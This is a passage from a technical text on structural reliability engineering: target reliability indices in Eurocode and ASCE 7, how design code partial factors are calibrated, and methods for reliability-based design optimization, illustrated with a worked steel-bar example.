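The categories are hard to apply consistently. Köhler points out that the table doesn't clearly define the relative cost of safety, which leaves engineers some freedom to choose a row. Moving one row up or down from the usual case changes the permitted failure probability by a factor of about 2 to 40.

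The first generation of EN 1990 sorts structures only by the consequences of failure. De Vries and colleagues list its recommended minimum values of β for low, medium and high consequences as 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3 over 50 years, and 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 over one year. Vrouwenvelder criticizes these targets because they don't depend on the cost of safety, which in theory they should, and because EN 1990 doesn't state whether they are based on economics or human safety.

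Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 Eurocode*, describes the second generation of the standard, which he dates to 2027. It keeps 3.8 as a central reference value, but national authorities set the actual targets. They should consider factors such as the consequences of failure, whether a failure gives warning, public aversion and the expense of reducing the risk. The new edition also adds a consequence class at each end of the scale. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, describe the discussion about the choice of target as ongoing.

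Köhler particularly doubts the yearly target of 4.7. It is high compared with other countries' codes, the results of cost optimization, and the reliability that the Eurocodes' own partial factors achieve. He also found no documentation of where it came from. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* also finds the yearly requirement conservative. Committees can instead base a target on the reliability of designs that have worked well in the past.

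### One year or fifty

EN 1990 treats 3.8 over 50 years and 4.7 over one year as the same requirement. If failures in different years are independent, and the structure doesn't deteriorate, then:

P₅₀ = 1 − (1 − P₁)⁵⁰

For small probabilities, the 50-year failure probability is about 50 times the yearly probability, P₁. The 50-year probability of 7.2 in 100,000 is therefore equivalent to about 0.14 in 100,000 per year, or a yearly β of 4.68.

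But the years are not independent, because the structure has the same strength and much the same weight every year. If a bar survives its first winter, it is less likely to be one of the weak ones, so its chance of failing in the second winter is lower. De Vries and colleagues calculate this for a concrete bridge without deterioration or growing traffic, and find that its yearly reliability is lowest at the start of its life. Adding up 50 first-year probabilities therefore overstates the probability of failure over 50 years.

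In our worked case, the yearly failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would become 49 in 100,000 over 50 years if the years were independent. If the bar instead keeps the same strength throughout and we draw a new maximum load each year, the 50-year probability is about 21 in 100,000. For this bar, a target β of 3.8 over 50 years requires λ = 2.01 and corresponds to a first-year β of about 4.5. A yearly target β of 4.7 requires λ = 2.09, or about 4% more steel.

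The simple conversion works much better when unpredictable loads dominate. By Köhler's rule of thumb, engineers can treat the years as independent if quantities that stay the same from year to year account for less than half of the variance. In our bar, strength accounts for about 80%. The conversion can also fail in the opposite direction. If a bridge corrodes or its traffic grows heavier, most of the failure probability may fall in its last few years. De Vries and colleagues warn that a safe early period could then compensate on paper for an unacceptable risk at the end, so they recommend yearly requirements.

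The reference period also matters when comparing countries. Maguire and colleagues give the target in ASCE 7-22, the 2022 edition, as a β of 3.0 for ductile failures in Risk Category II, which covers most ordinary buildings. They equate this with a yearly failure probability of 3 in 100,000. A β of 3.0 in a single year would mean 135 in 100,000, so the two figures are consistent only if the 3.0 applies to about 50 years. On that reading, ASCE 7 permits about 19 times the failure probability of EN 1990, which has a target β of 3.8. American buildings are not necessarily less safe, because the two standards can be based on different models. The 2022 edition also adds target reliability tables for tsunamis and extraordinary loads.

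ASCE 7-22 applies its reliability target to snow separately at each location, so design loads no longer depend only on how much snow usually falls. Baltimore's factored ground load rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot, while loads in cities like Minneapolis may decrease. Minneapolis gets similar amounts of snow every winter, but Baltimore usually gets little and occasionally gets a lot, so a roof in Baltimore needs a larger margin above the typical load to be equally reliable.

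### Different targets for the same building

Strengthening a finished building usually costs far more than adding the same strength during design. The optimal target reliability for an existing building is therefore lower, even if its collapse would do as much damage. In our worked case, making strength ten times as expensive reduced the optimal yearly β from 4.3 to 3.7. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target reliability for new, existing and historical structures*, recommend reducing β by 1.0 for existing structures. For historical structures, they recommend targets at least as high as those for new ones, because damage may be impossible to repair.

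NEN 8700 sets two targets for existing buildings. For those with medium consequences of failure, where wind is not the main load, the minimum β over 15 years is 2.5 for continued use and 3.3 for renovation work. An owner can therefore keep using a building with a β of 3.0 as it is, but an engineer who is strengthening it has to raise its β to 3.3.

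## Calibrating a design code to the target

Most engineers never calculate β, because they use the semi-probabilistic method and apply a code's partial factors to nominal loads and strengths. In the American format, the check is:

φ R_n ≥ γ_D D_n + γ_L L_n

Here R_n is the nominal strength, D_n is the dead load (the weight of the structure and everything fixed to it), and L_n is the live load (people, furniture and other movable things). The resistance factor φ is usually below 1, and the load factors γ are usually above 1. European codes divide the strength by a factor instead of multiplying it by φ, which is equivalent. Code calibration means choosing these factors so that designs that only just pass the check have a β close to the target.

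### Why one safety factor protects unevenly

Older codes mostly used a single safety factor. Bruce Ellingwood's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a NIST retrospective on the American work described below, gives the example of keeping the stress in a part below 60% of its yield stress, a safety factor of 5/3. The factor was a value judgement that the code writers based on experience, and nobody knew how likely such a part was to fail.

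A single factor treats all loads as equally uncertain. In fact, engineers can calculate dead load quite accurately from a structure's dimensions and materials, while live load is much harder to predict. Suppose strength, dead load and live load are independent normal variables with means equal to their nominal values, and their coefficients of variation are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25. The code requires a beam's strength to be 2.0 times the total load. If we set the total load to 1 and call the live load's share of it a, then:

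β = 1 / √(0.20² + (0.10(1 − a))² + (0.25a)²)

For beams that exactly meet the code's minimum, β is about 4.5 when live load is 20% of the total and about 3.5 when it is 80%. The beam with the higher share of live load is roughly 70 times as likely to fail.

A single safety factor can be dangerous when one load offsets another. The National Bureau of Standards, which developed the American load factors in 1980, gives the example of a structure whose weight presses down on its base while the wind pulls up on one side. At one point, the weight causes a compression of 400 pounds per square inch and the design wind causes a tension of 500. The net tension is 100 and the material can bear 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20% higher causes a tension of 600, which raises the net tension to 200 and uses up all the strength. According to the Bureau, engineers have attributed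 the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

### Choosing the factors

A committee first decides which structures and failure modes its rules will cover, because factors that suit office floors may not suit bridges. It then collects statistics on loads and strengths. The National Bureau of Standards study modeled strength as the nominal value multiplied by three uncertain ratios: tested strength to predicted strength, actual to specified material properties, and actual to nominal dimensions. For a common type of steel beam, these ratios averaged 1.02, 1.05 and 1.00. The average strength was therefore about 7% above the nominal value, and strength had a coefficient of variation of 0.13.

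Next, the committee takes a representative set of members that only just satisfy the old code and calculates β for each. The results show how reliable current practice is, and they often supply the target as well. Finally, a computer searches for the factors that minimize:

Σ w_i (β_i − β_target)²

Here β_i is the reliability index of design i under the new factors, and w_i is a weight that reflects how common that kind of design is.

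Suppose the committee in our example sets a target β of 3.8 and allows separate factors for dead and live load, with φ fixed at 1. Factors of about 1.64 on dead load and 2.22 on live load meet this target both when live load is 20% of the total and when it is 80%. Compared with the single factor of 2.0, the beam with 20% live load needs 12% less strength and the beam with 80% needs 5% more.

| Live load as a share of the total | β with one factor of 2.0 | β with 1.64 and 2.22 | β with 1.63 and 2.20 |
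| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.52 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 4.15 | 3.96 | 3.91 |
| 80% | 3.53 | 3.80 | 3.75 |

A beam with an even split has a reliability index of about 3.96, slightly safer than intended. Independent uncertainties partly offset each other, so a mixed load needs less strength than the average of the two extremes, but the code's formula adds the factored loads. No pair of factors can give exactly 3.8 in all three cases. If the committee weights the three cases equally, the least-squares factors are about 1.63 and 2.20, which put two beams slightly below the target and one slightly above it.

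A sum of squares penalizes a β above the target as much as one equally far below it. The cost example in the previous section gives a reason to doubt this, since the overly weak bar lost nearly four times as much money as the overly strong one. Some committees therefore use a formula that penalizes shortfalls more heavily.

### From Cornell's proposal to the American load factors

Alfred Freudenthal set out the basic probabilistic theory in papers in the 1950s. By the early 1960s there were also codes with several factors, including a Soviet specification and the American rules for concrete. Galambos, who helped develop the American method, writes in his history *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981) that the code writers had chosen these factors by intuition.

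Reliability theory was hard to apply to design codes partly because engineers seldom knew the full distribution of a load or strength. *A Probability-Based Structural Code* (Cornell, 1969) proposed a format that needed only means and measures of scatter, such as the standard deviation, and would look to designers much like the codes they already used.

Canada was the first to apply the approach to steel, in a specification that Galambos dates to 1974. In *Practical Approach to Code Calibration*, Siu, Parimi and Lind (1975) then described a general scheme for choosing a code's factors so that the code maintains predetermined levels of safety. They measured safety with an index based on means and variances, and used a reference set of designs that could differ from one limit state to another. Their example, the structural design section of the National Building Code of Canada proposed for 1975,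 covered four construction technologies and 11 limit states.

In the United States, Ravindra and Galambos published a method for steel buildings in 1978. Song, in *Topics in Structural Reliability*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the derivation. It starts from an approximate formula for β:

β = ln(R̄ / Q̄) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

R̄ and Q̄ are the mean strength and mean load effect, and V_R and V_Q are their coefficients of variation. The square root is inconvenient for a code because it ties the two sides together, so that the right factor for strength depends on how uncertain the load is. Ravindra and Galambos used an approximation by Niels Lind that replaces the root with 0.75(V_R + V_Q). The committee can then work out each side separately, and after a further adjustment the resistance factor becomes:

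φ = (R̄ / R_n) exp(−0.55 β V_R)

For the steel beams above, with a mean 7% over nominal, a coefficient of variation of 0.13 and a β of 3.0, this gives φ ≈ 0.86. The draft American steel specification of 1981 used 0.85 for beams.

Ravindra and Galambos derived the value of 3.0 from existing designs. They applied the formula for β to simply supported beams designed under the 1969 American steel code and found values of about 3.0 for the beams and 4.5 for their connections. They kept this difference as a starting point for the new factors. A connection costs little compared with the damage its failure can do, which is a good reason for a higher target, although the National Bureau of Standards study calls the exact size of the difference arbitrary.

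Galambos illustrates how uneven the old rules could be with the 1978 steel specification, which allowed two design methods. For one beam continuous over two 28-foot spans, the traditional method required a section weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. The other method, which accounts for the beam's ability to redistribute load after it begins to yield, allowed a section weighing 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. The proposed new rules led to the same lighter section.

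By then the main difficulty was the loads. A building often combines steel, concrete and masonry, and designers would have struggled if each material's committee had published its own load factors. In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood brought Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell to the National Bureau of Standards to develop one set of load factors for all materials. They published the results in June 1980 as *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*.

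The calculated reliability index β for designs under the existing codes ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls. The same brick wall had a β of 7.4 if someone inspected the workmanship and 4.7 if nobody did. Many common beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0. The targets were then set at 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes.

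They chose the factors that minimized the weighted squared difference in required strength, rather than in β. For each ratio of live to dead load, they compared the strength that would meet the target exactly with the strength that a fixed set of factors would require. For steel, they gave the greatest weight, 35%, to structures whose live load is twice the dead load. For concrete, which is heavier, they gave 45% to structures whose live load is half the dead load. These weights were estimates based on little data, but they affected the result considerably less than the range of ratios did.

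The final numbers also reflect several compromises. The best dead load factor was about 1.10, but the group doubted that the profession would accept such a low value and fixed it at 1.2. With that settled, the best live load factor was 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 or 1.61 for concrete beams, depending on the grade of reinforcement, and 4.10 for one type of brick wall with a very high target. The group chose 1.6 for all of them and left each material's committee to make up the difference through φ. The main check for floors became:

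φ R_n ≥ 1.2 D_n + 1.6 L_n

Galambos writes that judgement and experience are crucial to the process, and that probabilistic methods let committees make those judgements rationally instead of intuitively. The new factors entered the American load standard in 1982. According to Ellingwood's retrospective, they stayed essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition, and codes in Europe, Japan, Australia and elsewhere adopted similar load combinations.

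### Why targets come from the old code

The 1980 group looked for target values representative of existing designs, rather than deriving them from the costs of failure or the value of saving lives, because professionals generally agreed that designs for the most common loads were satisfactory. The new rules were supposed to produce essentially the same buildings overall, with less variation between them. A National Academies Press guide to calibrating bridge codes similarly advises that a larger safety margin is unnecessary if existing structures perform acceptably, and it recommends leaning towards past successful practice where the data are doubtful.

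One argument for this approach is that errors in the statistics largely cancel. Take the two beams with 20% and 80% live load, both designed with the old factor of 2.0. Their average β is about 4.0 if the coefficient of variation of strength is 0.10, and about 3.0 if it is 0.15. Suppose the true value is 0.15, but one committee uses 0.10 while another uses 0.15, and each chooses new factors that bring both beams to its own average. The strengths they require differ by less than 4%, even though their targets differ by about 1.0. With a fixed target of 3.8, correcting the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.15 would raise the required strength by 38% for the first beam and 30% for the second.

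Köhler makes the same point about insensitivity to modelling assumptions, but adds that biases in the models are harmless only if they affect everything under calibration in the same way. If the committee misjudges the scatter of wind loads alone, for example, it will still set the wind factor too high or too low relative to the other factors.

The other main argument is that people have tested the old rules by building with them. Buildings have been exposed to mistakes, unusual loads and everything else that a calculation of β leaves out, and few have collapsed. This is good evidence that typical designs are safe enough, but much weaker evidence that they are economical. A wall with a β of 7 and a wall with a β of 5 will both almost certainly stand, so nobody will notice that the first has more bricks than it needs. Experience with existing buildings also provides little evidence about new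 materials. Ellingwood notes that safety factors based on judgement work well while technology changes slowly enough for code writers to learn from experience.

The approach can also preserve choices that nobody has justified. The 1980 targets of 3.0 for gravity loads, 2.5 for wind and 1.75 for earthquakes correspond to nominal failure probabilities of about 0.13%, 0.6% and 4%, so the accepted calculated risk is about 30 times as high with earthquake loads as with gravity loads alone. Ellingwood and colleagues suspected that part of this gap might not be real, because of effects such as cladding helping to resist wind and structural members sharing loads. But they had no calculation to show that these effects were large enough. They kept the lower targets because structures did not seem to have problems, and said the profession might feel challenged either to justify the difference or to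 raise the factors for wind and earthquakes. They considered this a matter for profession-wide debate rather than for their report.

Köhler finds problems with every common way of setting the target. His objection to treating β as a property of the structure applies to any absolute target that an authority prescribes. A target derived from cost optimization is better justified, but the design formulas in existing codes contain conservative simplifications whose sizes vary and are mostly unknown. Two designs with the same calculated β of 3.8 may therefore not be equally safe. Calibrating to the old code's average avoids much of this problem, but it cannot show whether the overall level of safety is right.

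He suggests dropping the target altogether. The committee would instead choose the set of factors, r, that minimizes the expected total cost summed over all the design situations the code covers:

minimize Σ E[C_i(r)]

Each expected cost comes from Rackwitz's model in the previous section. The committee would no longer have to bring a grain store and a hospital to the same β, because the formula would directly include the greater damage from a hospital's collapse and the cost of strengthening each kind of structure.

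This goal is more consistent, but it gives up the main practical advantage of calibrating to past practice: errors in the statistics no longer cancel, because the failure probabilities enter the cost directly. The committee also needs a cost of failure for every situation. Köhler describes one method, which infers these costs from existing codes by assuming that current practice is optimal on average. The calibration would then depend on past practice again, through the cost figures. He also expects that the overall minimum may be difficult to find, because the factors can depend on one another.

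### How evenly real codes protect

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested Europe's rules on 810 design cases. These covered nine combinations of material and failure mode, including steel beams, masonry and foundations, under loads from wind, snow and a building's use. Each country can choose among three rules for combining loads. The simplest applies the full factors to permanent and variable loads together, and the other two allow certain reductions.

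| Rule for combining loads | Average β over 50 years | Standard deviation of β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full factors on both loads | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| Reduced variable or reduced permanent load, whichever is worse | 3.51 | 0.39 |
| Permanent load alone or reduced permanent load with variable load, whichever is worse | 3.48 | 0.37 |

The simplest rule comes closest to the target β of 3.8 on average, but its reliability also varies the most. β ranges from 2.4 to 4.5, so the calculated failure probability is about 2,400 times as high in the worst case as in the best. The other two rules fall clearly short of the target. Even so, countries had used different rules for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues knew of no evidence that any of them had led to more failures. They advise caution about the averages, which depend on the assumed distributions, and consider the spread a more robust result.

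Much of the spread comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for all variable loads. Köhler and colleagues searched for separate factors that bring β as close as possible to the target. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19, while the others rose to 1.60 for loads from the building's use, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard deviation of β dropped from 0.46 to 0.24, and differences between materials caused most of the remaining spread. Designers would only have to look up a few more numbers. Köhler and colleagues think the present unevenness wastes materials and hinders sustainable building.

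Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, reached similar conclusions for steel structures in Central Europe. They found that the recommended factors give a lower reliability than the level stated in EN 1990, and that loads from use, wind and snow need different factors. They also tried letting the factor for a variable load rise with that load's share of the total. An earlier Hungarian standard did this for snow, with factors from 1.40 to 1.75. A factor that varies this way directly remedies the problem in our three-beam example, where fixed factors could not suit every mix of loads.

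Committees sometimes have no old code to rely on. In *Reliability-Based Code Calibration of Pultruded Glass Fibre-Reinforced Polymer I-Section Beams*, Martins, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) calibrated a factor for failure in which a concentrated force crushes or buckles the thin upright part of a plastic beam. Europe's specification for such materials had no rule for this failure. The team used EN 1990's target of 3.8 and estimated the strength formula's error from 134 tests, finding coefficients of variation of up to 0.25.

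Their results were uneven in much the same way as in the three-beam example. When the beams failed by crushing, β was always lowest where permanent or variable load made up nearly all of the total load. When buckling was involved, β also depended on the beam's proportions, especially for materials with highly variable properties, so a single factor protected some shapes better than others.

Martins and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring closeness to the target. Least squares led to recommended factors of 1.20 for forces within the span and 1.40 for forces at the end of the beam. They then used a penalty function that Lind had proposed:

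Σ w_i [k(β_i − β_target) + exp(−k(β_i − β_target)) − 1]

The penalty grows roughly linearly when β is above the target and exponentially when it is below. With k = 150, the function almost rules out any shortfall. The recommended factors rose to 1.30 and 1.50. Köhler reports that the choice of penalty function usually has little effect on a calibration, but here it determined whether the target of 3.8 was roughly an average or nearly a minimum. Making it nearly a minimum required 7% to 8% more nominal strength.

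## Searching for the cheapest design that meets the target

A code's partial factors have to suit thousands of different structures. In RBDO, an engineer applies the target β directly to one structure, and a computer searches for the cheapest design that meets it. One equation was enough to solve the steel bar example, but for most real structures the computer has to try a design, estimate its failure probability, change the design and try again.

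The most direct approach is a two-level method, in which an outer loop chooses candidate designs and an inner loop runs a full reliability analysis on each. At the 1.4 million Monte Carlo runs per estimate calculated earlier, a search over 100 candidates for the bar would take 140 million runs. Moustapha and Sudret's survey gives a total of 100 million to a billion runs of the structural model for this approach, or 10,000 to 100,000 with more advanced simulation. If each run takes a minute, 100 million runs take about 190 years and 10,000 take about a week.

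The optimizer also has to calculate which way to change the design. A common method is to analyze the reliability of the current design, then repeat the analysis with each design variable changed slightly in turn. A structure with seven design variables therefore needs eight analyses per step. Random error in the estimates can hide the effects of these small changes. For example, a bar with 0.5% more steel is about 11% less likely to fail, but two separate estimates with 10% errors typically differ by about 14% by chance.

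One remedy is to test both designs on the same random loads and strengths, so most of the error cancels. This can bias the final design, because the search fits one set of random draws. Moustapha and Sudret suggest using larger samples or repeating the whole search.

### Two ways to use the first-order method

FORM needs far fewer runs than simulation, so many two-level methods use it in the inner loop. The reliability index approach (RIA) calculates β for each candidate and compares it with the target. For the bar with λ = 1.50, the closest failure point is 2.77 from the origin. This is less than the target of 3.8, so the bar needs more steel.

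The performance measure approach (PMA) fixes β in advance. It considers every combination of load and strength at a distance of 3.8 from the origin and looks for the one that leaves the least spare strength. For the bar, with means R̄ and S̄ and standard deviations σ_R and σ_S, the answer is:

g_min = (R̄ − S̄) − 3.8 √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

At λ = 1.50, g_min is 50 − 68.5 = −18.5 kilonewtons. The worst combination is a load of about 121 kilonewtons and a strength of about 103 kilonewtons. g_min is 15 kilonewtons at λ = 2.00 and zero at λ = 1.77, so PMA and RIA lead to the same bar.

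Lopez and Beck's *Reliability-based design optimization strategies based on FORM* reviews evidence that PMA is more stable than RIA and usually takes less computation. PMA only has to find a direction, because the distance is fixed. RIA has to find the failure boundary, which takes more steps when the boundary is far away, and there may be no boundary to find. If the load is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 kilonewtons, and the strength anywhere from 130 to 170, the bar cannot fail. RIA then has no failure point to find, while PMA still gives a margin of about 10 kilonewtons. In tests the paper describes, RIA failed to converge with uniform distributions like these, and also with Gumbel distributions.

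Both approaches share FORM's problems with strongly curved boundaries and multiple failure regions. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (Moustapha, Sudret and colleagues, 2016) avoids these problems by using simulation for a check much like PMA's. If the target failure probability is 1%, the computer can simulate 10,000 random cases, rank them by spare strength and look at the 100th worst. If the structure holds in that case, its estimated failure probability is below 1%.

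This also helps the optimizer when a design is very safe. The sample may then contain no failures, so the estimated failure probability stays at zero after a small change to the design. The spare strength in the 100th worst case still changes, and the optimizer can use that change to work out how much material to remove.

### Solving for the design and the failure point together

The point that FORM looks for lies on the failure boundary, and the line to it from the origin meets the boundary at a right angle. Single-loop methods add these optimality conditions to the design problem as constraints, which removes the inner loop. For the bar, the conditions reduce to setting g_min to zero in the formula above, which gives λ = 1.77 with no search over candidates.

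In larger problems the computer has to search for the best design and the failure point at the same time, and each depends on the other. Moustapha and Sudret cite a 2010 benchmark by Aoues and Chateauneuf in which single-loop methods often failed to converge if they started far from the best design, and high target values of β also caused problems. Goswami, Chowdhury and colleagues (2019) add in *Threshold Shift Method for Reliability-Based Design Optimization* that merging the loops often gives wrong results.

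When a single-loop method does converge, it can save a lot of time. Lopez and Beck minimized the volume of a square steel plate with a rounded cut-out at one corner, while keeping its highest stress below the yield stress. A finite-element model divided the plate into small pieces and calculated the stress in each. For a target β of 4 and lognormal variables, RIA took 816 runs of this model and about 3 hours and 20 minutes. A single-loop version of PMA, which updates an approximate failure point at each step instead of solving for it, took 96 runs and 27 minutes.

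### Alternating between design and reliability

Decoupled methods keep the two tasks separate but alternate between them. The best known is sequential optimization and reliability assessment (SORA), which comes from Du and Chen (2004), in *Sequential Optimization and Reliability Assessment Method for Efficient Probabilistic Design*. To apply it to our bar, let all the scatter in strength come from the steel, which bears 300 newtons per square millimetre on average. Each cycle then has two steps:

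1. Find the smallest cross-section that can carry an assumed load with an assumed steel strength. The first cycle assumes average values for both.
2. Use PMA to find the worst combination of load and steel strength for that bar at a distance of 3.8. These values become the assumptions for the next cycle.

| Cycle | Assumed load (kN) | Assumed steel strength (N/mm²) | Cross-section (mm²) | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
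| 1 | 100 | 300 | 333 | 0 |
| 2 | 127 | 219 | 578 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 119 | 201 | 591 | 3.80 |

The first bar has no margin and fails half the time. Its worst combination is a load of 127 kilonewtons with steel that bears only 219 newtons per square millimetre, and a bar needs a cross-section of 578 square millimetres to survive it. One more cycle gives the correct answer of 591 square millimetres. In effect, SORA has calculated partial factors for this bar of 1.19 on the average load and 0.67 on the average strength.

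*Saddlepoint Approximation for Sequential Optimization and Reliability Analysis* (2007) likewise states that sequential methods should converge within a few cycles. But SORA inherits FORM's errors. Goswami and colleagues also point out that when there are several limit states, changing the assumptions for one changes the design, and therefore β for the others, yet the usual method adjusts each one separately.

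An alternative is to raise the threshold of each constraint. For the bar, the optimizer would still use average values but would require 77 kilonewtons of spare strength. Each limit state needs only one number, however many uncertain quantities there are, so the computer can adjust all the thresholds together.

The method that needs the fewest model runs varies by problem. For the steel plate, Lopez and Beck found that PMA used 67% fewer runs than RIA on average and SORA used 56% fewer. For a short column, SORA used 66% fewer runs than RIA and PMA used 43% fewer. The number of runs also depends on how a method is programmed. On another test problem, Lopez and Beck's own versions of RIA, PMA and SORA needed about 1.2 to 1.7 times as many runs as published versions.

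### Where to spend the model runs

If one run of the structural model takes hours, even a few hundred runs take a long time. Surrogate models such as Kriging reduce the number further, but the engineer has to decide what the surrogate should approximate. It could predict the failure probability of each design, but every data point would require a full reliability analysis. It could instead predict g near the current candidate, but the computer would have to build a new surrogate for the next one. Moustapha and Sudret prefer a single surrogate for g that covers both the design variables and the uncertain quantities. For the bar, it would take the cross-section, steel strength and load as inputs, and each run of the structural model would help assess many candidates.

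This surrogate needs to be accurate only near the limit state. If the load is 100 kilonewtons and the strength is 170, an error of 20 in the predicted spare strength doesn't matter, because the surrogate still predicts that the bar holds. If the load is 119 and the strength is 120, an error of 2 can make it predict failure for a bar that holds. The adaptive method described earlier therefore starts with a few widely spread runs and adds the rest close to the predicted limit state.

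Moustapha and colleagues add a second stage during the optimization. For a given candidate, the computer calculates the quantile twice, once with the surrogate's predictions shifted up by 1.96 of their standard deviations and once with them shifted down by the same amount. If the two results are far apart, it runs the full model on some of that candidate's cases. The version in Moustapha and Sudret's survey does this only for candidates that appear to meet the constraints and improve on the best design so far, so it rarely runs the full model on designs that would be rejected anyway.

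The survey tests three versions of this approach on a problem with two design variables, a highly nonlinear limit state and a target β of 2. A direct search with the original model took about 10 million runs and found a design costing 1.33. PMA reached the same cost in 296 runs. The surrogate methods reached costs of 1.32 to 1.33 with median run counts of 36.5 to 52.5, and the two-stage version needed the fewest. No design that meets the target can cost less than the true optimum, so a cost of 1.32 probably means the design misses the target slightly.

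Moustapha and Sudret also minimized the weight of a 120-bar dome under uncertain snow loads. They considered only one kind of failure, a particular joint moving down by more than 10 centimetres, and set its target probability at 1%. The search took 154 finite-element runs. Two groups of bars had little effect on that joint, so the optimizer made them almost as thin as the design limits allowed.

### Larger problems

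Kriging becomes less accurate as the number of variables grows. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (Moustapha and Sudret, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 variables. One of its examples is a steel beam that corrodes for ten years under a fluctuating load. The beam has only two design variables, width and height, but 103 uncertain quantities, 100 of which describe the load.

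One solution is an emulator that takes only the width and height as inputs and predicts the whole distribution of g. Each training run combines one design with one random draw of all the other variables, but the emulator is trained only on the design and the result. A formula then gives the failure probability, so the search needs no inner loop. With 250 training runs, the two types of emulator gave median errors in the optimal cost of 0.6% and 0.9%. Kriging with all 105 variables had an error of 4.7%, which was still 3.3% after 1,500 runs. On a column with only five variables, Kriging was more accurate than the emulators.

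The target failure probability for the beam was 5%. If the target were 7 in 100,000, a few hundred runs would provide very little information about the tail, so the result would depend heavily on the shape that the emulator assumes for the distribution.

Topology optimization has the opposite difficulty, with few uncertain quantities but thousands of design variables. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* divides a simple beam into 4,427 elements and a three-dimensional one into 66,490. The optimizer sets the amount of material in each element. Testing a small change to each element separately would take thousands of reliability analyses per step.

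The method instead estimates all the slopes from ten random cases at a time. Let y be a response, such as stress, that causes failure when it exceeds z. The computer gives each case a weight:

w_i = exp(t y_i) / Σ exp(t y_j)

It chooses t so that the weighted average of y equals z, which gives the most weight to the cases closest to failure or beyond it. Large deviation theory, a branch of probability concerned with rare events, then gives an approximate slope for the logarithm of the failure probability:

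slope of ln P_f ≈ t Σ w_i × (slope of y_i)

The optimizer uses these slopes to find where adding material would reduce the failure probability most. If the ten cases include no failures, it can reuse cases from earlier steps.

The theory is better at estimating slopes than probabilities. For our bar at β = 3.8, it approximates the failure probability as exp(−β²/2), or 73 in 100,000, which is about ten times too high. But it implies that ln P_f falls by 3.8 for each unit increase in β, close to the true rate of 4.0. The method therefore uses the theory only for the slopes and estimates the probability by subset simulation every 20 steps. Optimizing the simple beam took 12,000 steps, with 120,000 structural runs for the slopes and at least as many for subset simulation. A two-level search with 10,000 Monte Carlo runs at every step would have taken 120 million runs.

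### Checking the final design

A search usually stops when the design has almost stopped changing. The estimated failure probability may still be wrong, so a careful engineer recalculates it for the final design, using the original structural model, new random draws, and a method that doesn't share the weaknesses of the one used in the search.

The topology study also used SORA with FORM to design the simple beam for a target failure probability of 1%. The resulting design used about a quarter less material than the large deviation design, so it would have looked better without a Monte Carlo check. But in 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, its estimated failure probability was 4%, compared with 0.9% for the heavier design.

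The large deviation method also missed its target in the other two examples. The optimizer's target was half the permitted failure probability, to leave room for error, but the final estimates were 0.12% against a limit of 0.1%, and 1.2% against a limit of 1%. Sampling error would not usually produce differences this large.

The check needs enough runs to detect an error that matters. Moustapha and Sudret tested the final dome with 1,000 runs of the original model, over six times as many as the search had used, and judged the surrogate accurate enough. If the target failure rate is 1%, a design that just meets it will fail only about ten times in 1,000 runs. A test of that size can detect a design that fails 3% of the time, but not one that fails 1.3% of the time.

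A design can also pass a check with no failures and still have a small probability of failure. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025) designs an aircraft wing to meet its requirements in a limited set of scenarios and slight variations on them, which avoids having to choose a probability distribution. A wing designed with 50 scenarios had no failures in 10,000 random tests. This is a good result for so few scenarios, but a wing with a true failure probability of 3 in 10,000, or a β of about 3.4, would still have no failures in about 5% of such sets of tests.

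The engineer should also check whether the search found the cheapest design. For the bar, one starting point is enough, because more steel always raises β. Complex structures often have many local optima, which are designs that no small change can improve. Lopez and Beck describe tests on an exhaust system with 144 constraints in which different methods and starting points led to different final designs. An engineer should therefore run the search from several very different designs, recalculate the failure probability of each result, and keep the cheapest one that passes. Global search algorithms, which sample the whole range of designs, are less likely to stop at a poor local optimum. They need many more evaluations, but this is practical when a surrogate performs most of them.

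## Why the cheapest design sits at the limit

A search for the cheapest design removes material until a constraint stops it. For the steel bar, the only constraint is the target β of 3.8, so the cheapest bar has a β of exactly 3.8. A short proof by contradiction shows why:

1. Suppose the cheapest acceptable bar has a failure probability strictly below the limit.
2. The failure probability changes smoothly with the cross-section, so a very slightly thinner bar is also within the limit.
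3. The thinner bar costs less.
4. The first bar is therefore not the cheapest, which contradicts the assumption.

Engineers call a constraint active when the best design meets it exactly. The proof requires only that cost rises with thickness and that the failure probability changes continuously with it. Because reliability also rises with thickness, only one thickness puts the failure probability at the limit, and every thinner bar fails the requirement. The same reasoning works with many design variables, as long as the designer can reduce at least one costly variable in small steps.

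Standard sizes are one exception. Our bar needs a diameter of about 27.4 millimetres. If the supplier sells bars only in whole millimetres, the designer has to buy the 28-millimetre bar, because the 27-millimetre bar has a β of 3.61 and fails the requirement. The 28-millimetre bar has a β of 4.03 and a failure probability of 2.8 in 100,000, well under half the limit. This margin depends on which sizes happen to be sold, and a slightly different load could have left almost none.

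A constraint other than the one on failure probability may determine the cheapest design. Suppose the bar is 3 metres long and must not stretch by more than 2 millimetres under the average load. An ordinary steel bar then needs a cross-section of about 714 square millimetres, which gives a β of about 4.8. The probability constraint is now slack, but the cheapest bar still sits at a limit, the one on stretching.

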